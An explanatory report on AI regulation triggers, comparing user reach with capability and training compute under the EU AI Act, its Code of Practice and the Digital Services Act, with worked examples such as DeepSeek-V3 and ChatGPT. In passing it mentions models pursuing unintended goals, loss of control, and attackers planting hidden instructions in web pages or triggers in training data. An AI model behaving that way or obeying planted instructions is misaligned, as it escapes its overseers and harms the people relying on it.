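# Should AI safety obligations depend on how many people use a model or on what it can do?

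## What reach and capability mean in AI rules

Several jurisdictions now have laws that require developers of advanced AI models to take safety measures, typically testing a model for dangers, publishing a safety plan, reporting serious incidents and guarding the model against theft. The laws do not cover most developers, so each law needs a trigger, a measurable condition that brings a model, a service or a developer under these duties. Two possible triggers are how many people use a model and what the model can do.

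Rules based on reach and rules based on capability can put the heaviest duties on different companies. Suppose one company runs a chatbot on a model well behind the best available, and 300 million people use it every month. A second company has a far more capable model and lets forty organisations use it. A rule that counts users would put the heavier duties on the first company, while a rule based on capability would put them on the second. The second company resembles the developer Anthropic. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026. The model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own.

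### Counting people

Reach is the number of people who use a model or service directly in a given period. This definition follows Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). It includes people who type questions into a chatbot and programmers who send requests to the model from code, but not people who only read an article the model wrote. The study excludes these readers because counting them would put every internet user within the reach of every major model, which would make the number useless to regulators.

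The number of users matters because it is a proxy for total exposure. If a chatbot gives seriously harmful advice to one user in 100,000 each month, it harms 3,000 people a month when it has 300 million users. With 4,000 users (forty organisations with a hundred staff each), it harms about one person every two years. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* argues that some models may cause harm in proportion to their number of users, and that the case for regulating those models aggressively grows with that number. It adds that facts about deployment rarely give a regulator enough information by themselves.

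Multiplying risk by the number of users works only where each use carries its own small risk. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, judge that the number of users tracks accidents and, to some extent, misuse. They doubt that it tracks the danger from a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend, or from one that is stolen before release. A user count also leaves out victims who are not users, such as a hospital's patients when criminals use a model to shut down its network. Nobody knows in advance how many users a model will have, so the count comes too late to govern how a developer trains the model or protects it before release.

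### Measuring what a model can do

Capability is what a model can do. Testers measure it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and with red-teaming, in which experts try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model. Neither is a reliable basis for a law, because a model that shows no dangerous behaviour in tests may still be capable of it, developers can choose tests that make their models look harmless, and testing can't begin until training is under way.

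Many of these laws therefore start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One Nvidia A100, a chip for AI data centres, performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. Reaching 10²⁵, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would take about 53,000 of these chips running at full speed for a week. Heim and Koessler put the price of that much computing at about $7 million in 2024.

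Compute is linked to danger in three steps. More compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts data. This relationship is regular enough that researchers have fitted curves to it, called scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on real tasks. A model that performs better can do more damage if people misuse it or if it pursues the wrong goals.

Compute predicts a model's abilities and risks only imperfectly. Larger models have done worse on some tasks, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. How dangerous an ability is also depends on who wants to attack and how well the defences hold. Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk but still defend using it, mostly on practical grounds. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a data-centre operator can check it without seeing the model's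 design. A developer who cuts compute to escape the law should also end up with a weaker model.

That last advantage has weakened. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which improved largely through training by trial and reward and through spending more computing time on each question. Its smaller sibling, o1-mini, beat many frontier models (those among the most capable at the time) at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold that California legislators had just proposed. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models once they are running, every existing compute threshold is still based on the computing used to train a model, not the computing used to run it.

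Heim and Koessler want to use compute only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look. That answers the objection that compute is a poor measure of ability, but it doesn't quite resolve the case of o1-mini, since a filter that misses such a model has failed at its only purpose.

### Model, service or developer

A law also has to specify whether it is measuring the reach or capability of a model, a service or a developer. The model is the weights (the numbers set during training) and the source code. The service is the product people use, including its interface, its filters and often several models. The developer is the company.

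Röttger and colleagues distinguish a model, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, from a service, such as ChatGPT. Ordinary users often don't know which model is answering them, and regulators can rarely tell from published user counts how many people used any one model. For example, ChatGPT as a whole had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, according to an OpenAI product lead cited by the investor-research firm Sacra. OpenAI's company-wide figure, which CTV News reported in 2026, was more than one billion active users and more than two million businesses, many of which presumably have customers of their own.

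An invented chatbot with 100 million monthly users shows how much a product's user count can differ from those of its models. A fast model answers most questions, and 95 million people get at least one answer from it. A slower, more capable model answers the hard ones for 20 million people, most of whom also use the fast model. The company also sells other firms access to the fast model. Those firms' apps have 60 million users. Half of them already get answers from the fast model in the chatbot, and the rest never open the chatbot.

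| What the law counts | Monthly users |
|---|---|
| The developer, across everything it offers | 130 million |
| The fast model, wherever it runs | 125 million |
| The chatbot | 100 million |
| The slower, more capable model | 20 million |

If the trigger is 50 million users, a law that counts users by model leaves out the more capable model, even though it is part of a service with 100 million users. When the company replaces the fast model with a new version, that version's count starts at zero, although the chatbot still has 100 million users. Counting by service avoids both problems but misses the 30 million people who use the same model only through other firms' apps. The company may not know about these people, because it sees the firms that pay for access but not their customers. Röttger and colleagues would therefore require the firms that run the apps to report users too.

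Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate developers than individual models, and their reasons concern capability. Powerful systems now combine several models with other software, and dozens of small models working in parallel may be as dangerous as one large one. Other dangers come from how a company operates. It may guard a valuable training method badly, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a threshold is annual spending of more than $1 billion on research and development of general AI models. They argue that legislators would have to revise this number less often because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do.

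Spending, however, measures neither reach nor capability. The proposal covers both only if the same few companies build the most capable and the most popular systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to be the case for the foreseeable future. The company with 300 million users and a mediocre model would escape their sample trigger if it spent $900 million. They might accept that gap because they designed the rule for the novel risks of frontier systems, but a lawmaker worried about the chatbot could not accept it.

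### Thresholds and graded duties

A developer that crosses a threshold takes on all of its extra duties at once, even if it is only just over the line. When there are several thresholds, the duties increase in steps. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the safety frameworks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written for themselves work this way, with capability thresholds that bring in stronger security and tighter controls on release.

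Other duties become stricter as the harm or risk increases. According to CSIS, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for lesser harm to health, rights or property. The AI Act also calls for measures in proportion to the severity and probability of the risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) connects that clause with older practice in safety engineering, where a common standard is to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Rules can combine graded duties with fixed thresholds. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million, with risks in between left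 to judgement.

Duties that take full effect at a threshold are easy to administer but also easy to game. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to exploit ambiguities in how to count training compute so as to stay just under the threshold. A graded duty removes that incentive, but someone has to estimate the harm that sets the grade, and Koessler and colleagues regard estimates of AI risk as still highly unreliable. Heim and Koessler suggest matching the duty to the quality of the measure, so that a crude measure such as compute triggers cheap duties, like notifying a regulator and running tests, while expensive and final ones wait for better evidence, such as the results of those tests. A user count suits a graded duty better than most measures do, because companies already track it and it changes every month. A law could require a larger programme of testing for every further ten million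 users, which would avoid a sudden large increase in obligations at any one point.

### Two kinds of risk

Risk from reach arises only because many people use the same model, even if each use does little harm. Röttger and colleagues argue that chatbots influence what their users read and how it is framed, so a slight slant shifts one person's views a little and, across millions of people, may shift public opinion. Two of their examples, neither of which requires a frontier model, are a model that tends to argue against AI regulation whenever the subject comes up and a model steeped in American norms. The second could lead to homogenisation, a fall in the variety of what people write, choose or believe.

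A model poses a capability risk when it can do something dangerous, even if few people use it. The standard examples are helping a small group attack computer networks or make a biological weapon.

The JRC study sharply distinguishes reach from capability. Reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes", but its harms "are almost certainly materialising right now" because so many people already use these models. Capability might lead to catastrophe, but experts disagree about how likely that is and exactly how severe it would be. Harm from reach comes from ordinary, well-meant use, while harm from capability depends more on bad intent, so developers need different methods to find and reduce each.

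"Almost certainly" is an inference from two facts, that models have biases and that very many people use them; the study does not measure a change in anyone's opinions. The claim about severity fits slow bias better than sudden failure, which is also a risk from reach. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a system that hundreds of millions of people, companies and public agencies rely on. An attacker who plants hidden instructions in web pages the system reads, or hides a trigger in its training data, could make it fail across the economy at once, even if the model has no catastrophic ability of its own.

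Koessler and colleagues define risk as likelihood combined with severity. By that definition, neither wide use nor high capability automatically creates the greater risk. If a chatbot with modest capabilities seriously harms one in 10,000 of its 300 million users in a year, it harms 30,000 people. A powerful model with a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of enabling an attack that harms 30 million people has the same expected toll. Researchers could check the first figure against surveys and medical records. Informed people's estimates of the second may differ a hundredfold, so which model a lawmaker considers riskier depends on whose estimate they believe.

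A single model can carry both risks, as a frontier model inside a popular chatbot does. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats closeness to the state of the art and impact through market reach as separate features in its definition of general-purpose AI. A frontier model may also have gained many more users by the time rivals overtake it, when it is modest by comparison but still has every ability it had at release. Heim and Koessler expect people to use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, which increases the harm a failure could do. Better models also fail less often in some respects, and in 2024 there were no data to show which effect was larger.

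## The EU AI Act and its computing-power threshold

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates most AI by what people use it for. Software that sorts job applications, for example, is subject to more duties than a spam filter. The Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that performs many distinct tasks and can go into many products. Such models have no single use to regulate, so the Act covers them in a separate chapter with two levels of duties.

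Every developer of such a model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model has "systemic risk", the developer must also test it, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks it poses at EU level, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the European Commission, the EU's executive, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models put on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

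### A draft with two tests

In late 2023 the member states' governments, which meet in the Council, were still negotiating this chapter with the European Parliament. The Council wanted rules for general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses, while Parliament wanted rules for the underlying models before anyone built them into a product. On 28 November the Council's presidency circulated a compromise to prepare for talks on 6 December.

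The compromise in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) put a model in the upper level if either it had high-impact capabilities or its reach gave it a significant impact on the EU's internal market. A model was presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, and to have a significant impact if it was available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The developer then had two weeks to notify the Commission, and could argue that its model was an exception and posed no systemic risk.

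At first, only the threshold for business users could have applied to any model. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model that a developer had officially reported as exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. The final Act lowered the compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP and removed the automatic effect of the user count.

| | Draft of November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute that creates a presumption | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁵ FLOP |
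| 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Enough to classify the model, unless the developer rebuts it | One factor in a Commission decision |
| Number of registered end-users | No role | One factor in a Commission decision |
| Duty to evaluate the model | All general-purpose models | Only models with systemic risk |

The change to the evaluation duty has received less attention than the thresholds, but it matters a good deal for popular models of modest ability. The draft would have required developers to evaluate these models by standardised methods even if they were not classified as systemic, whereas the final Act requires that testing only for models that are.

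The draft also covered models inside the largest online services, which the Digital Services Act already requires to assess their risks to society. It would have presumed that such a model met the corresponding duties of the AI Act, unless significant risks emerged that the Digital Services Act did not cover.

### Whether wide use can be enough

Article 51 of the final Act puts a model in the upper level if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts, if it finds "capabilities or an impact" on a par with the leading models. Most of the criteria for this decision, listed in Annex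 XIII, concern the model itself, such as its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and its training data. But point (f) covers the model's impact on the internal market due to its reach, and point (g) covers its number of registered end-users.

The draft's figure of 10,000 business users remains in point (f), but reaching it now establishes only one item on a list. It is an odd measure of reach because it counts the registered businesses to which the developer has made the model available, whether or not they use it. Under a literal reading, a large cloud company could meet the condition on the day it adds a model to its catalogue.

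Reach has a bigger role in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing "with model capabilities and model reach". Recital 111 applies the systemic-risk label to a model with high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", which repeats the draft's two tests almost word for word.

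Article 3(65), by contrast, defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Reach matters only as one of the ways such a risk can have a significant impact on the EU market. Under this wording, a risk is not systemic if any reasonably fluent chatbot would pose it when enough people used it.

Lawyers and researchers interpret these provisions differently. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) treats high-impact capabilities as essential and argues that a model must also pose a systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65). Röttger and colleagues consider it legally feasible to use reach as one criterion among others. Both interpretations can hold for a model near the frontier, where a large number of users could decide a close case. They lead to different results for a chatbot that has 300 million users but runs on a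 model well behind the best.

If the Commission designated that model, the company would reply that none of the model's risks are specific to high-impact capabilities, because it has no such capabilities. The Commission could answer that if only capability counted, the words "or an impact" in Article 51 and the mention of users in Annex XIII would be redundant. The company probably has the stronger argument, since a recital can help to interpret an article of EU law but cannot override it. The conflict dates from the draft, which combined a standalone test of reach with a definition tied to high-impact capabilities. The negotiators dropped the test but kept the sentence in the recital.

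A popular model can also leave the upper level after entering it. A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP may rebut the presumption with evidence that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The European Commission generally does not accept safety measures as such evidence, because they reduce a risk without showing that the model never posed it. But if a model falls behind because rivals improve, and its developer proves this, the extra duties end no matter how many people still use the model, unless the Commission returns it to the upper level under Annex XIII.

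### The case for counting compute

Compute suits the Act's procedure well because developers can estimate it before a model has any users to count. The Commission expects them to do so before a large training run begins, and they must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold. They may calculate the total from the model's design or from the hardware they used.

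Heim and Koessler add that a high threshold burdens wealthy companies but spares universities and start-ups, because ten times the compute costs about ten times as much. Compute is also one number with a stable meaning, whereas a benchmark goes out of date once models can answer most of its questions.

When the Act passed, its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covered the leading existing models, such as GPT-4, as well as any larger ones. Heim and Koessler distinguish models above, at and below the frontier, which in mid-2024 lay between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold at the top of that range would have covered only models larger than any in existence, which are the most likely to have abilities nobody has seen before. A threshold of 10²⁴ would have provided a wider margin of safety, but it would also have burdened many developers whose models later turned out to be harmless.

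The Commission also justifies the threshold by saying that so much compute indicates a model that could affect the EU market through its reach or through harm to health, safety, rights or society. This treats compute as a proxy for popularity as well as capability. Compute plausibly predicts popularity, because people tend to prefer better models and a company that has spent heavily on training wants customers. But this link is much looser than the link between compute and capability, which rests on fitted scaling laws. Price, marketing and a place on the phone's home screen also affect how many people use a model.

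Heim and Koessler would use compute to determine only some of the law's obligations. They would apply copyright and privacy duties to every general-purpose model, and would counter bias in hiring or education mainly through rules for those uses. Röttger and colleagues think such rules leave a gap, because a model that relies on gender stereotypes when writing stories may strengthen prejudice if millions of people use it, even though it makes no hiring decisions. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could combine compute with the number of users to cover the most widely used models, though only after release.

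### How capability slips under the threshold

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, asked whether a model's risks change at any particular amount of compute. Hooker concluded that the link between a model's compute and its danger is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes both judgements and calls efficiency gains the most widely discussed threat to governance by compute. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about the purpose of a threshold, which can be useful as a first filter without measuring risk precisely.

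The reply works only while the filter catches most of the models that need a closer look. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. If that rate held from August 2024, a model that then took 10²⁵ FLOP to train would have taken about 1.7 × 10²⁴ a year later and 2.8 × 10²³ after two years. By early 2027 it would take less than 10²³, the level at which the Commission starts to treat a model that generates language as general-purpose. The estimate comes from frontier models and may not describe every developer, but even at half that rate, models trained with far less compute than the threshold would reach the abilities it originally marked.

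Developers can also save training compute by reusing models they already have. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from answers produced by a large "teacher" model. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommend that regulators allow for savings of up to about ten times when they assess reused models. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, keeps it internal and uses it to train a student with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If distillation saved the full factor of ten, the student would be about as capable as the teacher but fall below the threshold. The Commission's counting rules close only part of this gap, because a developer must include the compute used to generate private training data but not the compute used to train the model that generated it.

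The third method is to use more computing on each answer. Thresholds don't count this computing at all, as the case of o1-mini showed. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more computing per answer can usually replace about a 100-fold increase in training computing. A developer could then get the performance of a 10²⁶ FLOP model from one trained with 10²⁴, but every answer would cost far more. The extra cost is affordable for forty organisations looking for software vulnerabilities but ruinous for a free chatbot with 300 million users. This method therefore works best for a powerful model with few users.

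Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper that draws on Hooker's essay, recommends thresholds that change over time, further tests alongside them and clearer rules for counting FLOP. Cohere develops models, so it has a commercial interest in where the threshold is set, but its first recommendation is already law under Article 51, which requires the Commission to update the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

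The hard part is deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold. If a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the threshold should fall, because reaching that level takes less compute each year. If "systemic" means as capable as the most advanced models, as in Article 3(64), the threshold should rise as those models advance. Heim and Koessler favour this second reading of the Act but acknowledge good reasons for moving a threshold in either direction. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the Commission's guidance of April 2026.

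### More models above the line, cheaper ones below it

Each year the threshold misses a larger number of capable models, and it also covers more models in total. In July 2024 Heim and Koessler identified one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, with officially reported training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a few others estimated to be above it. Pistillo and Villalobos put the total at around 20 by the end of that year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports about 30 by April 2025 and forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Its median forecast for models above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the Council's draft, is 81.

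Many of those 165 models will be modest by the standards of 2028, and their developers could try to rebut the presumption for each one. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would have to read every set of arguments. The forecast raises concerns about this load on governments and about excessive burdens on a growing number of developers. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would roughly halve the list, but it would also remove models considerably more capable than those that seemed alarming in 2024.

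The cost of *running* a model at a given level of ability has also been falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. It cites an earlier finding by Epoch AI that prices fall by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level of performance, and another study that found a yearly fall of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

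These are prices for using models, so they can't be compared directly with the sixfold yearly fall in training compute. But they do affect reach, because when the cost of an answer falls tenfold, a company can give the same ability to ten times as many people on the same budget. More efficient training brings models of a given ability below the threshold, while lower running costs let companies offer them to many more people.

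### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. DeepSeek's technical report gives the two numbers that the usual formula needs, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of training text (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is

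6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is about a third of the EU threshold.

The figure is low because it counts only active parameters, the ones V3 uses for a given token. V3 has 671 billion parameters in all, but it consists largely of specialised parts, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. A conventional model of the same size uses every parameter for every token, so training it on the same text would have taken about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the threshold.

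Further training would hardly have brought V3 closer to the threshold. The Act counts fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage in which developers refine a model. Heim and Koessler report that this usually adds around 1% to the total and that the largest increase they know of among general models was 14%, which would bring V3 to 3.7 × 10²⁴. To reach the threshold, DeepSeek would have had to use about twice as much compute on further training as it used originally.

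In January 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. It ran on V3 and on R1, a reasoning model that the company built from V3. Millions of people were using a model that the compute threshold left in the lower level. R1 was also close to the best models of the day in mathematics and coding, so the threshold missed a model that arguably belonged in the upper level for both its capability and its reach.

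*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o, which came out seven months before V3, used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost twelve times as much as V3. Some later models have also stayed low. Kimi K2, released in July 2025 by Moonshot, another Chinese company, has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But V3 was only a factor of three below the threshold. Heim and Koessler report that the compute behind notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and a developer that started from V3 and kept up that pace would cross the threshold in about ten months. The threshold probably covers the large successors of such models but not the efficient ones.

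DeepSeek may also benefit from publishing V3's weights, because the Act exempts qualifying open-source models from some of the basic documentation duties unless they have systemic risk. Staying under 10²⁵ FLOP can therefore spare the developer of an open-source model some of these basic duties as well as the additional duties for systemic risk.

### Counting a model's users

Annex XIII would let the Commission consider how many users DeepSeek has, which requires a way to count them. Röttger and colleagues propose counting a person as a user of a model in a given month if that person sends it more than N requests. N should be higher than one, to exclude people who try the model only once, but low enough to include casual users. The provider counts accounts if a service requires registration and internet addresses if it doesn't. Counting addresses is less exact because the same person may connect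 from home, from work and by phone.

Röttger and colleagues define a "provider" as whoever makes the model available, which is often not the company that developed it. This matters most for open models. DeepSeek can count the people who use its own app, but anyone with enough hardware can run V3 on other servers, and DeepSeek can't count those users. So each provider above a certain size would report a monthly figure for every general-purpose model it offers, and the regulator would add up the reports for each model. Röttger and colleagues expect a sensible reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would require hundreds of providers to report. The threshold for treating reach as a factor in systemic risk would be much higher, probably in the millions. They suggest collecting reports for several months before setting either threshold, because nobody yet knows how users are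 distributed among models.

A developer's own figures are not enough to show how many people use its model. In a hypothetical case, six million people in the EU use a model each month through the developer's chatbot. Another 2,000 customers use it through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Of these customers, 1,998 are individual programmers and two are companies. One company has a homework app that three million people use, and the other has a travel app that one million use.

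| Who reports | What it counts | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | People using the chatbot | 6,000,000 |
| Developer | API customers | 2,000 |
| Homework company | People using its app | 3,000,000 |
| Travel company | People using its app | 1,000,000 |
| Regulator's sum | All four reports | 10,002,000 |

The developer alone would report 6,002,000 users, because four million people appear in its records as two API customers. Adding the companies' reports would include those people but overcount the total. Suppose 900,000 people use both the chatbot and one of the apps. The regulator would count each of them twice, and would also count the two companies as users. The true number is about 9.1 million. If the threshold were ten million users, the model would fall well below it on the developer's report and just above it on the combined reports, even though it had not reached the threshold.

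Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect. The effect depends on how many people use several products built on the same model, and the overlap could be large if most of the apps on a phone use the same few models. Still, in this example double counting adds about 10% to the true figure, while relying on the developer alone misses a third of it. A regulator could allow for double counting by setting the trigger a little higher.

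They reject downloads, search traffic and news coverage as proxies for use. These measure attention, and none of them shows how many people in the EU used a particular model last month or whether that number has since fallen. They want monthly figures so that a model could lose its status when people stop using it.

The Commission treats every version that a developer derives from the same large training run as one model, whatever name the developer sells it under. If a user threshold used this definition, V3 and R1 would count together, and a company could not reset its user count by releasing an update, although a new training run would start a new count.

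The legal basis for the reports is less secure. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand them. Annex XIII also refers to *registered* users. This excludes people who use a chatbot without an account and, read literally, includes people who signed up once and never returned. The number of people who used the model during the month would be a better measure of reach.

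### Duties written for other risks

Even if the Commission designated a model because of its many users, the resulting duties might do little about the harms of wide use. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote, turns the Act's broad duties into detailed measures. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Röttger and colleagues examined the Code's third draft and found that it gave risks from wide use lower priority. The four risks it singled out all come from frontier capabilities, and the drafters had deliberately narrowed the list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. The draft listed risks to democratic processes and to non-discrimination in an appendix of other risks for possible consideration.

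The final Code, published in July 2025, kept the same emphasis. Its four specified risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, but they have more discretion over which of these to include. Harmful manipulation comes closest to the concern that a popular chatbot may shift public opinion, but it covers strategic attempts to distort what people believe or do, which excludes a slight, unintended political slant.

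Some of the measures do not address risks from reach. For example, protecting a model's weights from theft does not reduce a cultural bias that ordinary users encounter every day. Other measures could address risks from either reach or capabilities. A developer must report how it has assessed and reduced its model's risks, and Röttger and colleagues note that this report could include tests for bias as well as for dangerous abilities. They conclude that the commitments are compatible with addressing risks from reach. However, a developer can meet the commitments without ever testing for bias.

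Röttger and colleagues also identify drawbacks to giving reach more weight. More companies would face the heavier duties, regulators would need experts in social effects as well as in security, and disputes over bias could make the law more contentious in countries that regard bias as a political matter. They do not try to decide whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

### Designation in practice

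The European Commission's published Q&A on the Act, as of April 2026, explains how the Commission can designate a model under Annex XIII but mentions no model it has designated, though it may have designated some. Article 52(6), in the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the Act, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to protection for trade secrets.

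The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

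The Commission's examples of what might decide a designation concern capability. For the models behind AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, it names the model's autonomy and its use of tools. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) also relies on capability when it argues that the Commission should designate ESM3, a model trained on biological sequences with about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. One of its grounds is the type of data the model takes in and produces, which Annex XIII also lists.

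## ChatGPT and Grok under the EU's Digital Services Act

In the AI Act, a model's number of users is one of the criteria listed in Annex XIII. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), passed in 2022, regulates online services rather than models, and its heaviest duties depend on user numbers. They apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot in this group. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, was already subject to the same duties because X was in the group.

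### Designation by user count

Platforms and search engines must publish their average number of monthly EU users at least every six months. If the figure reaches 45 million, the European Commission can designate the service a very large online platform (VLOP) or a very large online search engine (VLOSE). The Act sets no deadline for this decision. Designated services take on heavier duties four months after the Commission notifies the company.

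Companies count their own users, and PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) points out that the Commission publishes their figures without endorsing the methods behind them. The method hardly matters for most designated services, but it could matter for those close to the 45 million threshold, such as the games platform Roblox, which declared 46.6 million users, and the pornography site XNXX, which declared exactly 45 million. A service can also lose its designation if its user numbers fall. The Commission ended the designation of another pornography site, Stripchat, in May 2025, and the extra duties lapsed four months later.

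The Commission doesn't have to show that a service is dangerous before designating it. According to *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), Amazon published a user count above 45 million for its online shop on 17 February 2023 and received the Commission's preliminary findings five days later. Amazon challenged its designation, but the EU's General Court dismissed the case in November 2025, accepting that legislators could treat shops of this size as a possible source of risk to society.

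Applying the DSA takes much less judgement than applying Annex XIII, at least about size. But the threshold applies only to services that fit the Act's definition of an online platform or a search engine. A chatbot that was neither could have 200 million users in the EU without facing any of the heavier duties. This is why people argued about what kind of service ChatGPT is, even though nobody disputed that it was large enough.

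### What designation requires

The central duty is a risk assessment, which the company must carry out at least once a year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks. It has to examine how the design, functioning and use of its service could contribute to four kinds of harm:

- the spread of illegal content
- damage to fundamental rights
- damage to elections, public debate or public security
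- damage to public health, to minors, or to people's physical and mental well-being, including through gender-based violence

The DSA's systemic risks, unlike the AI Act's, need not come from high-impact capabilities, so a careless answer about medication counts even if any chatbot could have given it.

The company must then take measures against the risks it has found. These must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", a standard quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. An independent auditor checks compliance every year, and the company needs a compliance department separate from the rest of the business. Researchers vetted by the authorities can request internal data to study systemic risks. A public archive must show each advertisement, who paid for it, whom it targeted and how many people it reached. Fines for breaches can reach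 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

Some of these duties suit a chatbot better than others. The archive is useful because ChatGPT began showing advertisements in Europe in August 2026 and chooses them partly by the topic of the conversation. The Act also lets researchers collect publicly visible data from a service without being vetted. This works for a social network, where anyone can read a post, but normally only the user sees ChatGPT's answers. Researchers will mostly have to study those answers through vetted access, which has been slow. PPC Land reports that Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and that researchers had withdrawn six of them.

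The duty to assess new features before release could be the most demanding. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* notes that AI products change quickly through model updates and that companies have little guidance on how to assess them. If an update counts as a feature with a critical effect, OpenAI will have to assess it before releasing it.

Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites two estimates of what compliance costs a single large platform: $150 million, from the research arm of the technology industry group CCIA, and €260 million a year, from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. A company of OpenAI's size can pay that but a small one could not, which is one reason to reserve such duties for services with tens of millions of users.

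### From the published figure to the duties

OpenAI's figures cover only people who use ChatGPT's web search. This feature was well below the threshold in its early months. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives 11.2 million users as of October 2024 and an average of 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025. According to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*, OpenAI published an average of 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025 on 22 October 2025.

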